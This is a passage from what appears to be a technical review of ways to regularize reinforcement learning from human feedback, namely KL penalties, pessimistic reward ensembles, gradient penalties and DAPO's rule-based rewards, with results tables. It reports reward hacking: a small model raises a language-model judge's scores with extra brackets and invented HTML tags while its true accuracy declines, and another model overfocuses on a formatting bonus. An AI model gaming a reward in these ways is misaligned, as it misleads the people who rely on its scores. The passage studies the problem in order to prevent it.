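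Their framework uses the same β for the opponent and for the policy's KL penalty, so weakening the KL penalty also increases pessimism about the reward. Sharing β is convenient but not necessary. Another derivation in the same paper gives the formula with its signs reversed, which raises uncertain rewards. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism, and the reason to adopt it is to prevent exploitation.

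Hahami and colleagues cite a finding by Coste and colleagues that pessimistic rules reduce exploitation. They also cite a warning by Eisenstein and colleagues that the reward models in an ensemble, like Q-functions, can share the same errors. Taking the lowest score can even work worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

### Avoiding sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do not require the policy to stay close to a reference model. They argue that a mistakenly high reward is often a narrow peak, while a good answer should keep most of its reward after a small change. For example, a judge might overrate a wrong answer only when it has one particular kind of formatting.

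The method penalizes the squared size of the policy gradient, which measures how quickly the expected reward changes as the network's weights change. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

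The next table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses on a set of general instructions.

| Win rate | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

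Ackermann and colleagues tuned each penalty separately, so a badly chosen KL coefficient is unlikely to explain the difference. However, GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the test does not measure agreement with people.

Replacing the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarization task from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty did not achieve the same result. Late in each interval, the gradient shrank and the reward model's predictions became more accurate, which fits the proposed explanation.

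The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits text very well. A reward model can also be wrong across a broad, flat region. The gradient penalty would not steer the policy away from such an error and could even favor it.

### Dropping the penalty for checkable answers

Shah and colleagues generally got higher accuracy with weaker KL penalties when a program could check the answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL term for this kind of task, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its initial version anyway.

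That would not be a good reason if the reward were unreliable, because the penalty should then prevent a large departure. The argument therefore depends on how DAPO computes its rewards. A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the correct one and −1 otherwise. To reduce errors in this check, DAPO rewrites the problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c. A lucky guess or faulty reasoning can still earn the full reward, but the model cannot raise its score with persuasive writing.

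DAPO, which removes the penalty, raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 50 percent. The published comparison adds five other techniques one at a time, so it does not show how much removing the penalty contributed. DAPO still limits individual updates, because its objective gives no further credit for moving a token's probability below 0.8 times or above 1.28 times its value when the response was sampled. These limits move with the policy, so they slow its departure from the original model but do not cap the total distance.

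According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and OLMo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilize training.

Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics problems suggest that the right choice depends on the checker. They trained two small models, once with a rule that compared final answers and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as a judge that could see the correct answer. The table's figures are all true accuracies.

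| Accuracy | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule as the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made little difference to the larger one's. With the judge as the reward and no penalty, the larger model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems. The smaller model learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, so its scores rose sharply while its true accuracy declined.

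Rule-based rewards can also distort training in milder ways. The reward included a bonus for correct formatting, and without a penalty the smaller model concentrated too much on this easier goal. On a harder set of problems, an unpenalized model kept improving on the easiest questions after 250 steps while its accuracy on the hardest fell slightly. Ackermann and colleagues call this reward hacking too, although the checker made no mistakes.

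Exact checks are available for only some tasks. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that these checks mostly require short answers, such as a number or a brief expression. A simple program cannot assess a long proof in ordinary language. If developers use a language model to judge such work, the reward is again a learned estimate that the policy can exploit.
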